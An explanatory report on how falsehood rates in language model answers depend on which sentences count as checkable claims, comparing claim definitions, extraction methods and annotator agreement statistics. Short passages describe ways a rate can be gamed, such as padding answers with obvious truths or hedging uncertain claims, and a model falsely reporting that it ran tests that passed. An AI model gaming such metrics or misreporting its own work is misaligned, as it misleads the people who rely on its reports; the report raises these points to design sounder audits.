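# How reliably checkable claims can be separated from opinions in language model output

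## How a falsehood rate depends on which sentences count as claims

A falsehood rate is the number of false claims made by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, divided by the number of checkable claims it makes. A checkable claim is a statement specific enough that evidence could show it to be true or false. Model answers also contain non-claims, such as opinions, advice, speculation and remarks too vague to check. Calculating the rate requires separating these from the checkable claims. People do not always classify a statement the same way, and the results of programs that do this sorting at scale do not always match people's judgments.

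Suppose a user asks whether the Eiffel Tower is worth a visit and gets this (invented) answer:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Its breathtaking summit stands 450 metres above the ground. Book your ticket in advance and go up at dusk. The tower has changed the way people think about architecture.

The opening date is correct. The next sentence is mixed, meaning it contains both a checkable claim and an opinion. The word "breathtaking" is a matter of taste, but the stated height is wrong, since the tower is 330 metres tall. A piece of advice follows. The last sentence is so vague that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The answer's falsehood rate depends on which of these an evaluator counts as claims.

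| Sentences counted as claims | False | Counted | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dated fact only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| The dated fact and the mixed sentence | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Those two and the vague generality | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| All four sentences | 1 | 4 | 25% |

The first row excludes every sentence that contains an opinion, which also removes the only error in the answer. The last two rows assume that the evaluator counts the generality and the advice as true, which lowers the falsehood rate. If the evaluator instead marked anything without supporting evidence as false, the rates in those rows would be 67% and 75%. Counting more sentences as claims can therefore raise or lower the rate. Differences between the rows are large in a sample of four sentences, but the same differences would appear across thousands of answers with the same mix of sentences.

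### The selection step and the verdict step

Written out, the falsehood rate is

$$R = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of checkable claims and $F$ is the number of those that are false. The selection step of an evaluation decides which sentences or claims go on to be checked, and so fixes $N$. The verdict step decides whether each selected claim is true, false or undecided, and so fixes $F$. The selection step also puts a ceiling on $F$, because an error in a sentence that nobody selected never reaches the checker.

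In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) recommended a similar separation, with one process to work out what claims a statement makes and another to judge whether those claims are true. Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. They gave three reasons for keeping the processes apart: different evaluators then judge the same claims, outsiders can see at which stage each decision was made, and developers can automate one process before they know how to automate the other.

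OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, defines the "hallucination rate" as the percentage of factual claims that contain minor or major errors. For its tests on public benchmarks, OpenAI had o3, one of its older models, list the factual claims in each answer. Then o3, with a browsing tool, marked the claims as true, false or unsure in batches of ten. The claim-listing prompt, which OpenAI published, in effect defines the rate's denominator. It restricts the list to real-world facts relevant to the question, leaves out fiction, and counts a repeated claim once. Its worked example splits a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama into six claims. The prompt has no rule for advice, vague generalities or mixed sentences, so the handling of those cases is left to o3.

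OpenAI also measured the falsehood rate on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the automatic grader for that test against people. The people judged claims that the grader had already extracted, and agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This check tested only how the grader judged the claims it extracted, because the people never saw any checkable claims it had missed.

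The selection step can vary most on sentences that mix checkable claims with opinion, because an evaluator can keep them, drop them or cut them up. Claimify, the system presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), cuts them up. A language model reads each sentence of an answer and discards it, keeps it whole, or rewrites it to leave only the checkable part. For example, one sentence described an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and the rewritten version kept the figure without the phrase "mind blowing". The same step discarded a recommendation to use public transport on arrival and a remark that many archaeological discoveries have changed our understanding of history.

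FActScore and SAFE, two measures of factual accuracy, break up everything in a text and check all of it. FActScore was designed for biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact. In more varied text, this approach produces "claims" such as "I am 1000% better", and a model can lose marks for sentences that nobody could have verified. To avoid this, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built *VERISCORE*, an automatic measure of factual accuracy in long answers that extracts only claims they consider verifiable.

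Their data also show that the falsehood rate depends heavily on how verdicts are counted after claims have been selected. Human annotators compared 320 extracted claims with Google search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. If only contradicted claims count as false, the rate is 9 out of 320, or 2.8%. Excluding the inconclusive claims gives 9 out of 185, or 4.9%. Counting every claim that wasn't supported as an error, as Song and colleagues did when they went on to score models, gives 144 out of 320, or 45%. A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which method the evaluator used.

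### What a certificate of a low falsehood rate would state

The choice of which sentences count as claims matters more when a rate serves as a guarantee. A certificate might read, "With 95% confidence, no more than 2% of the checkable claims in this model's answers to customers' tax questions are false." The limit is 2%, the confidence level is 95%, and the population of outputs it covers is the model's answers to customers' tax questions.

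Evans and colleagues proposed that an industry or government body certify AI systems as truthful before deployment only if they meet a set standard. The standard would concern "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This is a narrower numerator than all false claims. For the denominator they listed several options, including claims, words, questions answered and conversations, and they warned that dividing by claims gives developers a reason to pad answers with obvious truths. For example, adding to the Eiffel Tower answer that Paris is in France and that the tower contains iron would lower its rate from 50% to 25% without correcting the error. Evans and colleagues suggested combining several measures to weaken this incentive.

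Certifying a low limit on the falsehood rate also takes a large sample. If a fraction $p$ of claims is false, the chance of finding no falsehood among $n$ independent claims is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, this chance falls to 5% when $n$ is about 3,000, so an auditor must check roughly that many claims and find none false to certify a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. Claims from the same answer are not really independent, so the required number is higher.

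The falsehood rate depends just as much on which prompts are tested. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on prompts representative of ordinary use. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows a rate of 1% or less on the public benchmarks, which ask for biographies and for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts. The grading procedures also differed, so the kind of question may not explain the whole gap. Still, a certificate based on the benchmarks would have given ChatGPT users little information about the accuracy of the answers they were getting.

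Counting errors by response instead of by claim can change which model looks more accurate. On the ChatGPT prompts, o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than the older GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a higher share of responses with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). Both differences are small and may be noise.

Current reporting of falsehood rates falls well short of certification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the model's predecessor. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that the figure temporarily dropped to 2% after the launch, then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and the test run. Two Stanford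 researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the model's technical report omits the number of test items, which anyone outside the company would need to attach a confidence level to the result. It is also unclear what the 4.2% is a percentage of. The launch page discusses hallucination in connection with the model's misleading statements about its own abilities, so the figure may have little to do with claims about the world.

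### Precision and recall

When a program carries out the selection step, evaluators usually compare its choices with labels made by people, and report two numbers. Precision is the share of the sentences the program selects that really contain a checkable claim. Recall is the share of the sentences containing a checkable claim that the program selects. If $TP$ is the number of sentences it rightly selects, $FP$ the number it wrongly selects and $FN$ the number it wrongly leaves out, then

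$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

A method can easily raise its precision at the expense of its recall, or the reverse. Metropolitansky and Larson had people label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and 63% were found to contain a checkable claim. A program that selected every sentence would therefore have perfect recall and a precision of 63%. One method they tested, DnD, came very close to that, with a recall of 99.6% and a precision of 63.5%. VeriScore's extraction method had a much higher precision, 98.2%, but a recall of only 67.8%.

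Low precision adds non-claims to the denominator of the falsehood rate, and their effect depends on the verdicts they get. Low recall leaves out checkable claims, which barely changes the rate if the missing claims are false about as often as the selected ones. But if, for example, the program tends to skip mixed sentences and the model makes most of its mistakes there, the measured rate will be much too low.

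### Measuring agreement between annotators

Calculating precision requires a correct label for each sentence. In practice, trained annotators decide the labels, and there are competing definitions of a checkable claim that they could apply. The level of agreement between annotators therefore limits how meaningful any program's precision and recall can be.

Take 100 sentences from model answers and two annotators, A and B, who label each one independently.

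| | B: checkable | B: not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: checkable** | 56 | 7 | 63 |
| **A: not checkable** | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| **Total** | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of sentences that both annotators label the same way. They agree that 56 of the 100 sentences are checkable and that 30 are not, so their agreement is 86%. The other 14 are disputed sentences, which one annotator calls checkable and the other does not. Each annotator labels 63 sentences checkable, so comparing their totals would not reveal the disagreement.

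Some of that 86% would have come about by luck. If A and B had each handed out their 63 "checkable" labels at random, both would have called a given sentence checkable with probability 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.397, and both would have called it not checkable with probability 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.137. Chance agreement $p_e$ is the sum, about 53%. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and asks how much of the room above chance the annotators filled:

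$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.534}{1 - 0.534} \approx 0.70$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement can be large when one label dominates. Suppose that in a batch of encyclopedia-like answers, both annotators call 83 sentences checkable, both call 3 not checkable, and they again split on 14, seven each way. Percentage agreement is still 86%, but each annotator now calls 90 of the 100 sentences checkable, so chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.22. Kappas are therefore hard to compare across material with very different shares of checkable sentences, and a kappa is easier to interpret when reported with the percentage agreement and the share of each label.

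Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, worked out from all the labels pooled together. In the first example $D_o$ is 0.14. The pool holds 200 labels, 126 of them "checkable" and 74 "not checkable", and two labels drawn from it at random differ with probability 0.469. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.14/0.469, which again comes to 0.70. With two annotators and complete labels the two measures usually land close together. The advantage of alpha is that it also works with more annotators and with gaps in the data. Metropolitansky and Larson needed this, because they had three annotators and in the main round only two of them labelled any given answer.

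Researchers often translate these numbers into words. The most common scale comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, gave stricter advice: rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. The annotators' 0.70 in the worked example is therefore "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. Both scales are conventions, and Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Neither is based on a calculation of how much disagreement would make a falsehood rate unreliable, and an auditor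 trying to certify a limit of 2% may find 0.70 far too low.

What the annotators agreed about also matters. Song and colleagues twice reported "substantial" agreement, using Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows more than two annotators. The first value, 0.77, came from three people choosing which of two lists of extracted claims had less unverifiable content. The second, 0.73, came from three people deciding whether search results supported a claim, which is the verdict step. Neither task required annotators to mark each sentence in an answer as checkable or not, which is the judgment that sets the denominator.

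## Choosing a definition of a checkable claim

Annotators disagree partly because their instructions don't cover some cases. The basic definition of a checkable claim is enough to classify easy sentences, but it doesn't specify whether to count forecasts or statements that begin with "I believe". Researchers have written several fuller definitions, and the one an auditor chooses determines how cases like these are classified.

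### Five definitions in use

ClaimBuster is a program that picks out claims for fact-checkers. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes its training data, 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016, which people sorted into three classes. Non-factual sentences include opinions, beliefs and many questions. Unimportant factual sentences state a fact that the public wouldn't care to have checked, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister." Check-worthy factual sentences state a fact that the public would want checked, such as the number of jobs lost in the past month. About 66% of the sentences were non-factual, 10% unimportant and 24% check-worthy. A definition that covers only the check-worthy class therefore leaves out about 30% of the factual sentences.

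Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told its volunteers during the 2015 election that a claim was "an assertion about the world that can be checked". This proved too short as more sentences came in. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, replaced it with seven categories, which volunteers applied to subtitles from political TV shows:

- personal experience
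- quantities in the past or present
- correlation or causation
- current laws or rules of operation
- predictions
- other types of claim
- not a claim

Volunteers chose one category per sentence, and the researchers then converted the categories into "claim" and "non-claim". They expected this to leave less room for personal bias than asking volunteers directly whether a sentence is a claim. They counted quantities, causal statements, laws and predictions as claims, and "other types of claim" (quotes, voting records, statements about public opinion) as non-claims. They excluded this last category because volunteers often confused it with "not a claim" and because Full Fact seldom writes about such claims, which is a judgement about importance. Among the 4,080 sentences on which most volunteers chose the same category, 19% fell into the four claim categories. Including "other types of claim"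 would have raised that to 42%.

Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduce *AFaCTA*, a system that helps experts label political speeches and tweets. They define a factual claim as a statement that explicitly presents some verifiable fact, meaning one specific enough to guide a fact-checker. In their example, "Birmingham is small" is too vague, "Birmingham is small, compared to London" might be verifiable, and specifying that the comparison is of population makes it verifiable. The word "explicitly" excludes facts that are assumed but not stated, such as the assumption in "The pizza is delicious" that pizza is a food.

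The remaining two definitions were made for model answers. In VeriScore, Song and colleagues look for a single "event" or "state", with the details of time and place needed to identify it. An event is a change, such as the founding of Nvidia in California in 1993, and a state is a standing condition, such as Westborough being a town. They also instruct the extracting model to exclude, among other things, stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions.

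Metropolitansky and Larson took their basic definition from Ni and colleagues and turned it into guidelines for labelling Copilot's answers. These guidelines also shaped Claimify. A sentence counts as checkable if it contains a statement detailed enough that a fact-checker would know how to find relevant evidence. Annotators had to ignore whether the statement was true, relevant to the question or cited, and whether evidence existed.

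That last instruction differs from Full Fact's definition, which requires readily available evidence. For example, a model that has read a tenant's lease might answer, "Your lease requires two months' notice." This statement passes Metropolitansky and Larson's test because it is specific and anyone with the lease could check it, but it fails Full Fact's because the public can't see the lease. VeriScore would probably exclude it too, since its instructions call for facts that can be checked against sources such as Wikipedia. For an auditor of a model that works mainly with private documents, this choice could determine whether most of the model's statements count as checkable.

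### Checkable and check-worthy are different properties

Strictly speaking, a check-worthy claim is a checkable claim that the public or a fact-checker would also want checked, but some datasets use the label more loosely. Ni and colleagues found examples in a set of COVID-19 tweets from CheckThat!, a series of research competitions on automated fact-checking. One tweet, labelled check-worthy, accused Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to politicise things and scare people. Ni and colleagues argue that this is an interpretation of other people's intentions, which no objective evidence could settle. Another tweet, labelled "not check-worthy", reported that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown, which anyone could check. Ni and colleagues conclude that checkability and check-worthiness are "perpendicular", meaning that you can't infer one from the other.

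Full Fact deliberately left importance out of its definition. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues argue that judging importance is an editorial decision best left to fact-checkers, because importance is subjective, depends on context and keeps changing. Claims about the EU, for example, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum.

Fact-checkers make that judgement in different ways. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, compared the selection policies of several organisations. Snopes follows its readers' interests. FactCheck.org looks for factual statements that it suspects are wrong, asks the speaker for evidence, and does a full check only if the evidence falls short. In one set of debate transcripts, only one of 880 sentences was picked by all nine organisations compared. Allein and Moens doubt that check-worthiness is a suitable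 filter for detecting claims.

Under its policy, FactCheck.org mostly publishes checks of claims that already looked false and that the speaker couldn't support. Some datasets label a sentence check-worthy if FactCheck.org published a check of it, so a program trained on them may learn to select suspicious claims. A falsehood rate calculated from the claims it selects would then be too high, because many true claims would be missing from the denominator.

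Using one label for whether a claim is checkable and whether it is worth checking also loses information. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) labels Hebrew sentences from Israel's parliament with a scheme that combines ClaimBuster's three classes with Full Fact's categories. Its instructions to GPT models for applying the three classes define "not worth checking" to include both obvious truths and subjective opinions. "The sun rises in the east" and "Chocolate ice cream is the best dessert" therefore get the same label, although only the first is checkable.

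An auditor measuring falsehoods should select claims by whether they can be checked. If some errors matter more than others, the auditor can grade their severity at the verdict step, as OpenAI does when it separates major errors from minor ones.

### How the definitions handle hard cases

The table shows how each definition classifies nine kinds of sentence. Some classifications come from explicit instructions and others from labelled examples. "No rule" means the published material leaves the decision to the labeller.

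| Kind of sentence | ClaimBuster | Full Fact | AFaCTA | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sentence | Counts | No rule | Counts | Factual part counts | Factual part counts |
| Fact after "I believe" | Counts | No rule | Counts | No rule | No rule |
| Superlative | Depends on wording | Counts if it ranks a quantity | Counts if specific | No rule | No rule |
| Prediction | Promises don't count | Counts | Counts if specific | Hypotheticals don't count | Speculation doesn't count |
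| Causal claim | No rule | Counts | Counts | No rule | No rule |
| Attributed opinion | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Personal experience | Counts, as unimportant | Doesn't count | Counts if specific | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Vague introduction | No rule | No rule | Doesn't count | No rule | Doesn't count |
| Normative statement | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

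Most of the definitions count a mixed sentence as checkable if part of it is factual. When a governor thanks "my wife of 34 years", the gratitude is subjective, but the length of the marriage can be checked. This approach causes problems when the opinion is inside the factual part. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man who played "a pivotal role in Project Green", which their guidelines reduce to the claim that he played a role in it. If he only booked the meeting rooms, the reduced claim is true even though the original sentence is badly misleading.

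Ni and colleagues argue that "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" remains checkable with "I believe" in front, because a false claim can do harm with or without those words. They criticise an earlier dataset of tweets for excluding all opinions. In ClaimBuster's training examples, the label depends on what follows "I think". "I think the Head Start program is a great program" is labelled non-factual, while a sentence that begins "I think everybody understands" and goes on to describe the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression is labelled check-worthy. Goldin and colleagues likewise mark as worth checking a remark that Israel is now 66 years old, though the speaker adds "I believe".

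Hedges matter more in model answers, because developers can train a model to hedge. If hedged claims didn't count, a model could lower its falsehood rate by putting "I think" before every uncertain claim. If they count in full, an appropriately hedged false claim gets the same penalty as one stated flatly. Counting hedged claims but reporting them separately avoids both problems. Words such as "could" need their own rule, since they can change what the sentence asserts. Claimify's guidelines treat "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation, but "aspirin could cause bleeding" states a known risk that evidence can support.

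Superlatives can be classed as checkable claims or as opinions. Full Fact counts rankings as quantities, such as the UK being the largest importer from the Eurozone. Arslan and colleagues label the "worst financial crisis" sentence factual, but not a candidate's view that raising taxes is "the worst thing we could do". Ni and colleagues say that "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" could express either a feeling or a fact that university rankings and surveys could confirm, and they decide that it is verifiable. This seems inconsistent with their Birmingham scale, where the comparison with London was only a maybe, since "best" is as undefined in the MIT sentence as "small" is in that comparison. They do accept that naming a particular ranking makes such a claim more verifiable.

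The definitions disagree more about predictions. Full Fact counts as checkable a forecast by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, that school funding would fall by 5% by 2019. Ni and colleagues accept predictions and pledges that are specific and clear, and even count a governor's promise to "fix the darn roads". In ClaimBuster's examples, promises are non-factual. Predictions are difficult partly because there are two things to check. Evidence can settle today whether someone made the prediction, but it may take years to find out whether it comes true. If a model says that interest rates will fall next spring, an auditor working in winter can only mark the claim undecided. It makes more sense to count predictions whose date has passed, along with reports of other people's forecasts, and to list the rest separately.

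Full Fact and AFaCTA name causal claims as a category, with "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" as Full Fact's example. ClaimBuster's training material labels as an opinion the statement that the country has "suffered because we haven't had leadership", though the vagueness of "leadership" may explain that label better than the word "because". VeriScore's definition of a claim as describing an event or state fits causal claims poorly. Song and colleagues say that a sentence about Andrew Johnson's impeachment setting a precedent for later ones can't be broken into small claims without losing its context. An extractor might turn "the bank failed because of the new law" into "the bank failed" and "there was a new law", which can both be true when the original sentence is false.

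An opinion becomes checkable when it is attributed to someone. "Collaboration is important" is a judgement, but a reader can check whether Jane said it. Claimify's instructions therefore require keeping the attribution, and VeriScore keeps quotations with their source. ClaimBuster's annotators also labelled Richard Nixon's account of what Senator Kennedy had said about "trigger-happy Republicans" as check-worthy, but only after six of them had skipped it and others had given it 14 labels. Full Fact's conversion, by contrast, classes quotes as non-claims. When the attributed statement is itself factual, the guideline has to specify which part to check. A model that writes "according to the manufacturer, the drug has no side effects" may quote accurately but still leave the reader with a false belief.

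Full Fact excludes personal experience, such as "I woke up at 7am today", because the public usually can't check it. VeriScore excludes it too, but ClaimBuster counts a speaker's statement that he is a minister's son. Language models also make statements about themselves, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", which a coding assistant's logs can show to be false. Claimify's guidelines exclude a model's statements that it couldn't find something or can't answer. That exclusion is reasonable when measuring errors about the world, but an auditor of AI agents would want to count false reports of what the agent did.

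Model answers often introduce a list with a vague general sentence. Claimify's guidelines give the example "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:" and exclude it when specific effects follow. The sentence is arguably checkable on its own, and Full Fact's volunteers could have classified it under causation. The better reason to exclude it is that the list makes the same point in detail, so counting both would add a claim that is almost certainly true to the denominator.

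All five definitions exclude normative statements, such as "We need to cut the business tax rate in America." But checkable claims can also use normative wording. Full Fact notes that statements of law often contain the word "must", so "you must file by 31 January" is a checkable claim about tax rules, while "you should file early" is advice. VeriScore's rules would exclude "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen every hour" because it is an instruction, even though following it would be dangerous. For medical or legal answers, an auditor could count the factual claim that an instruction implies, in this case that the dose is safe.

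### Sentences, extracted claims and elements

The definitions also apply to different units of text. ClaimBuster, Full Fact and AFaCTA label whole sentences. VeriScore and Claimify extract claims and rewrite them as short statements that stand alone. Metropolitansky and Larson also evaluate extraction by element, meaning each separate piece of information in a sentence.

One paper uses the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" to explain the difference between evaluating claim extraction by sentence and by element. One method might extract the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another might extract the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both methods correctly recognise that the sentence contains a checkable claim, so they score the same at sentence level. Evaluating by element shows that the first method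 kept the opinion and lost both numbers.

Now suppose a model gets the stripes wrong and writes 15. If the whole sentence counts as one claim, that claim is false and the error rate is 100%. The second method gives two claims, one of them false, so the error rate is 50%. The first method gives no false claims, because "numerous" is still true. Sentence labels are the easiest for people to apply, but they treat a sentence with one error among six facts the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong. They also penalise a model for putting more facts in each sentence.

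Extracting claims works better for mixed sentences, but the number of claims then depends on how finely the method splits each sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same 396 answers, using the same language model. VeriScore's method produced 7,475 claims and DnD's produced 29,036, nearly four times as many. DnD found claims in far more of the sentences and also extracted more claims from each of them, 4.6 on average against VeriScore's 2.9.

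There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but someone could go on to extract "California exists". Such fragments are nearly always true, so including them lowers the measured error rate. Splitting can also count one error more than once. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, into four overlapping claims, including that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums and that it is one of the best in the world. If the praise is wrong, the model may be penalised twice.

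An extracted claim can also lose context. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes John Smith defending government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If it is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim could be marked false because of his views about healthcare, even though the original sentence would still be true.

People don't always agree on the units either. Goldin and colleagues had three annotators divide sentences into claims before labelling them, and all three found the same set of claims in only 65 of 100 sentences. A practical compromise is to have people label whole sentences first, then mark the checkable elements in those that contain any. The falsehood rate can then be calculated per element, while the sentence labels show where annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to check.

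### What a written guideline must settle

A definition of one or two sentences won't settle these matters. Before anyone starts labelling, the guideline needs to fix at least the following:

- **Evidence.** Can annotators assume access to private documents, tool logs and paid databases, or only to public sources? The guideline also needs a cut-off date, because a prediction can become checkable between the answer and the audit.
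- **Specificity.** Examples close to the line help more than a general rule. Ni and colleagues' experts decided that a promise to make a state's roads "the envy of the nation" was verifiable, since someone could compare them with other states' roads. They rejected a statement that "evil acts" had made people feel less safe. Other careful readers might reverse both decisions, so annotators need to see such rulings in advance.
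- **Hard cases.** Each kind of sentence in the table needs a ruling and an example from the model being audited. For attributed statements, the ruling should say whether to check the attribution, the content or both.
- **Unit and splitting.** The guideline should say when to stop splitting, what to do with repeated claims, and whether words like "pivotal" stay in the claim.
- **Context.** A list item that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a report of what a company did, depending on the line that introduces the list. AFaCTA looks at one sentence on either side, while Claimify's selection step looks at five. People labelling model answers can usually read the whole answer.
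- **Ambiguity.** Claimify drops a sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity, even if another part of the sentence is clear and checkable. An auditor who does the same should report how many sentences this removes.
- **Doubt.** Ni and colleagues let annotators answer "maybe" and then asked which way they leaned. Metropolitansky and Larson had theirs mark each label as high or low confidence. Either method gives every sentence a final label while keeping a record of which ones were close calls.

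## Agreement among people labelling political speech, news and tweets

Most measurements of how well people agree on which statements are checkable claims come from human speech and writing, such as election debates, political television, tweets and news articles. The published kappas and alphas range from 0.30 to over 0.9. The studies differ in their definitions, annotator training, material and choice of statistic, any of which could explain why one figure is higher than another. The most useful comparisons for an auditor are the few that change one of these and keep the rest nearly the same.

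### ClaimBuster kept the annotators who agreed

ClaimBuster was the largest of these labelling efforts and used sentences from US presidential debates. Arslan and colleagues recruited 405 paid participants, 91% of them students, and collected labels over 26 months. Participants labelled each sentence as non-factual, unimportant factual or check-worthy factual. They could open the four preceding sentences for context and skip any sentence they were unsure about. Before starting, everyone labelled 40 practice sentences, and the website showed the correct class with an explanation after each one.

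About one sentence in ten was a hidden test, drawn from 1,032 "screening" sentences on which three experts agreed. A correct answer scored −0.2, confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one scored 2.5, and any other mistake scored 0.7. Arslan and colleagues kept participants who had labelled at least 50 sentences and whose average score was zero or lower. Someone who made only 0.7-point mistakes could get up to 22% of the screening sentences wrong and still pass, but someone who made only 2.5-point mistakes could get no more than about 7% wrong. Only the labels from the 101 people who passed counted. Many of the other 304 may have stopped early, since they contributed about 85 labels each on average, against about 620 for those who passed.

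The 101 retained annotators saw screening sentences 9,986 times and made 511 errors, an error rate of 5%. This rate is a poor guide to how far people agree on ordinary sentences. People with high error rates on the same screening sentences had already been removed, and the experts had agreed on these sentences, so the hardest cases are probably missing. Pay per sentence also rose with performance on the screening sentences and fell with the share of sentences skipped, which encouraged participants to match the experts and discouraged them from admitting doubt.

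Even so, retained annotators skipped 20.6% of the sentences at least once. Long sentences were harder to label than short ones, but length wasn't the only difficulty. In one 19-word remark, the speaker asked for the record to show that Ross Perot "took the first shot at the press". Retained annotators skipped it six times, and it took 15 labels to settle on "non-factual". The remark uses a figure of speech, but it also makes a claim that someone could confirm from a transcript.

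The number of labels per sentence also suggests disagreement. The website stopped collecting labels for a sentence once at least two retained annotators had chosen the same class and that class had more than half of the retained labels. Two matching labels were therefore enough, and 58% of sentences have exactly two. If the website followed this rule strictly, the first two annotators must have disagreed on the other 42%.

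The true share is probably lower. The rule can never stop at four labels, yet 329 sentences have exactly four and only 220 sentences were still unsettled at the end, so the website must have collected some labels it didn't need. Some of the disagreement was also about importance. Only 35% of the sentences finally labelled "unimportant factual" have exactly two labels, compared with 64% of the non-factual ones. Still, the evidence points to far more disagreement than you would expect from a 5% error rate.

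Arslan and colleagues did not report agreement corrected for chance, and nobody else can calculate it from the published files, which give each sentence's final class but not the individual labels.

### Full Fact got higher agreement from a narrower definition

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues (2018) recruited 80 volunteers through Full Fact's newsletter, who were therefore already keen on fact-checking. The volunteers made 28,100 annotations of 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of 14 episodes of four British political programmes. They saw each sentence with the two before it and chose one of the seven categories described earlier. A sentence left the pool once it had five annotations.

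Across all seven categories, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46. The researchers then tried two ways of converting the categories into "claim" and "non-claim":

| Counted as claims | Counted as non-claims | Left out | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Causal statements, laws, other claims, not a claim | Personal experience, predictions | 0.70 |
| Quantities, causal statements, laws, predictions | Personal experience, other claims, not a claim | Nothing | 0.53 |

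The volunteers, programmes and statistic were the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the definition. It arises partly because two awkward categories were left out, and partly because numbers are easy to spot.

The published counts of disagreements show how this happened. Of the 1,718 disagreements, the largest group (668, or 39%) was between "other type of claim" and "not a claim". Konstantinovskiy and colleagues overstate this group as most of the disagreement. Both conversions treat these two categories as non-claims, so all 668 disagreements disappear. Of the rest, 752 are still between a claim and a non-claim under the broader definition, but only 189 are under the narrower one.

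An auditor might well want to count "other type of claim" as a claim, since the category includes quotations and voting records. If it had been counted that way, 1,065 of the disagreements would have remained. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues give no alpha for this version. It might not have been lower than 0.53, even though more sentences would have been in dispute, because claims and non-claims would have been more evenly balanced, which reduces the agreement expected by chance.

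Counting only claims about quantities raised agreement but left out most claims. Among sentences where most volunteers chose the same category, 1,721 fell into a claim category other than personal experience, and only 403 of these were about quantities. Full Fact's fact-checkers didn't want to miss so many claims, so the researchers adopted the broader definition despite its lower alpha. An audit that counted only quantities could likewise have excellent agreement but miss a model's claim that the tetanus vaccine causes infertility.

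### Experts disputed one sentence in seven in governors' speeches

Ni and colleagues (2024) had only two annotators label the 816 sentences of four speeches that state governors gave in 2022. Both were PhD students who knew US political speeches and the research on claim detection. They worked independently from a written guideline and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. They then debated their disagreements until they had a final label for every sentence.

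The two experts' labels matched those final labels 92.8% of the time on average. There were only two possible labels, so exactly one expert was wrong whenever they disagreed. If they kept every label they had agreed on, they must have disagreed on about 14.5% of the sentences, or 118.

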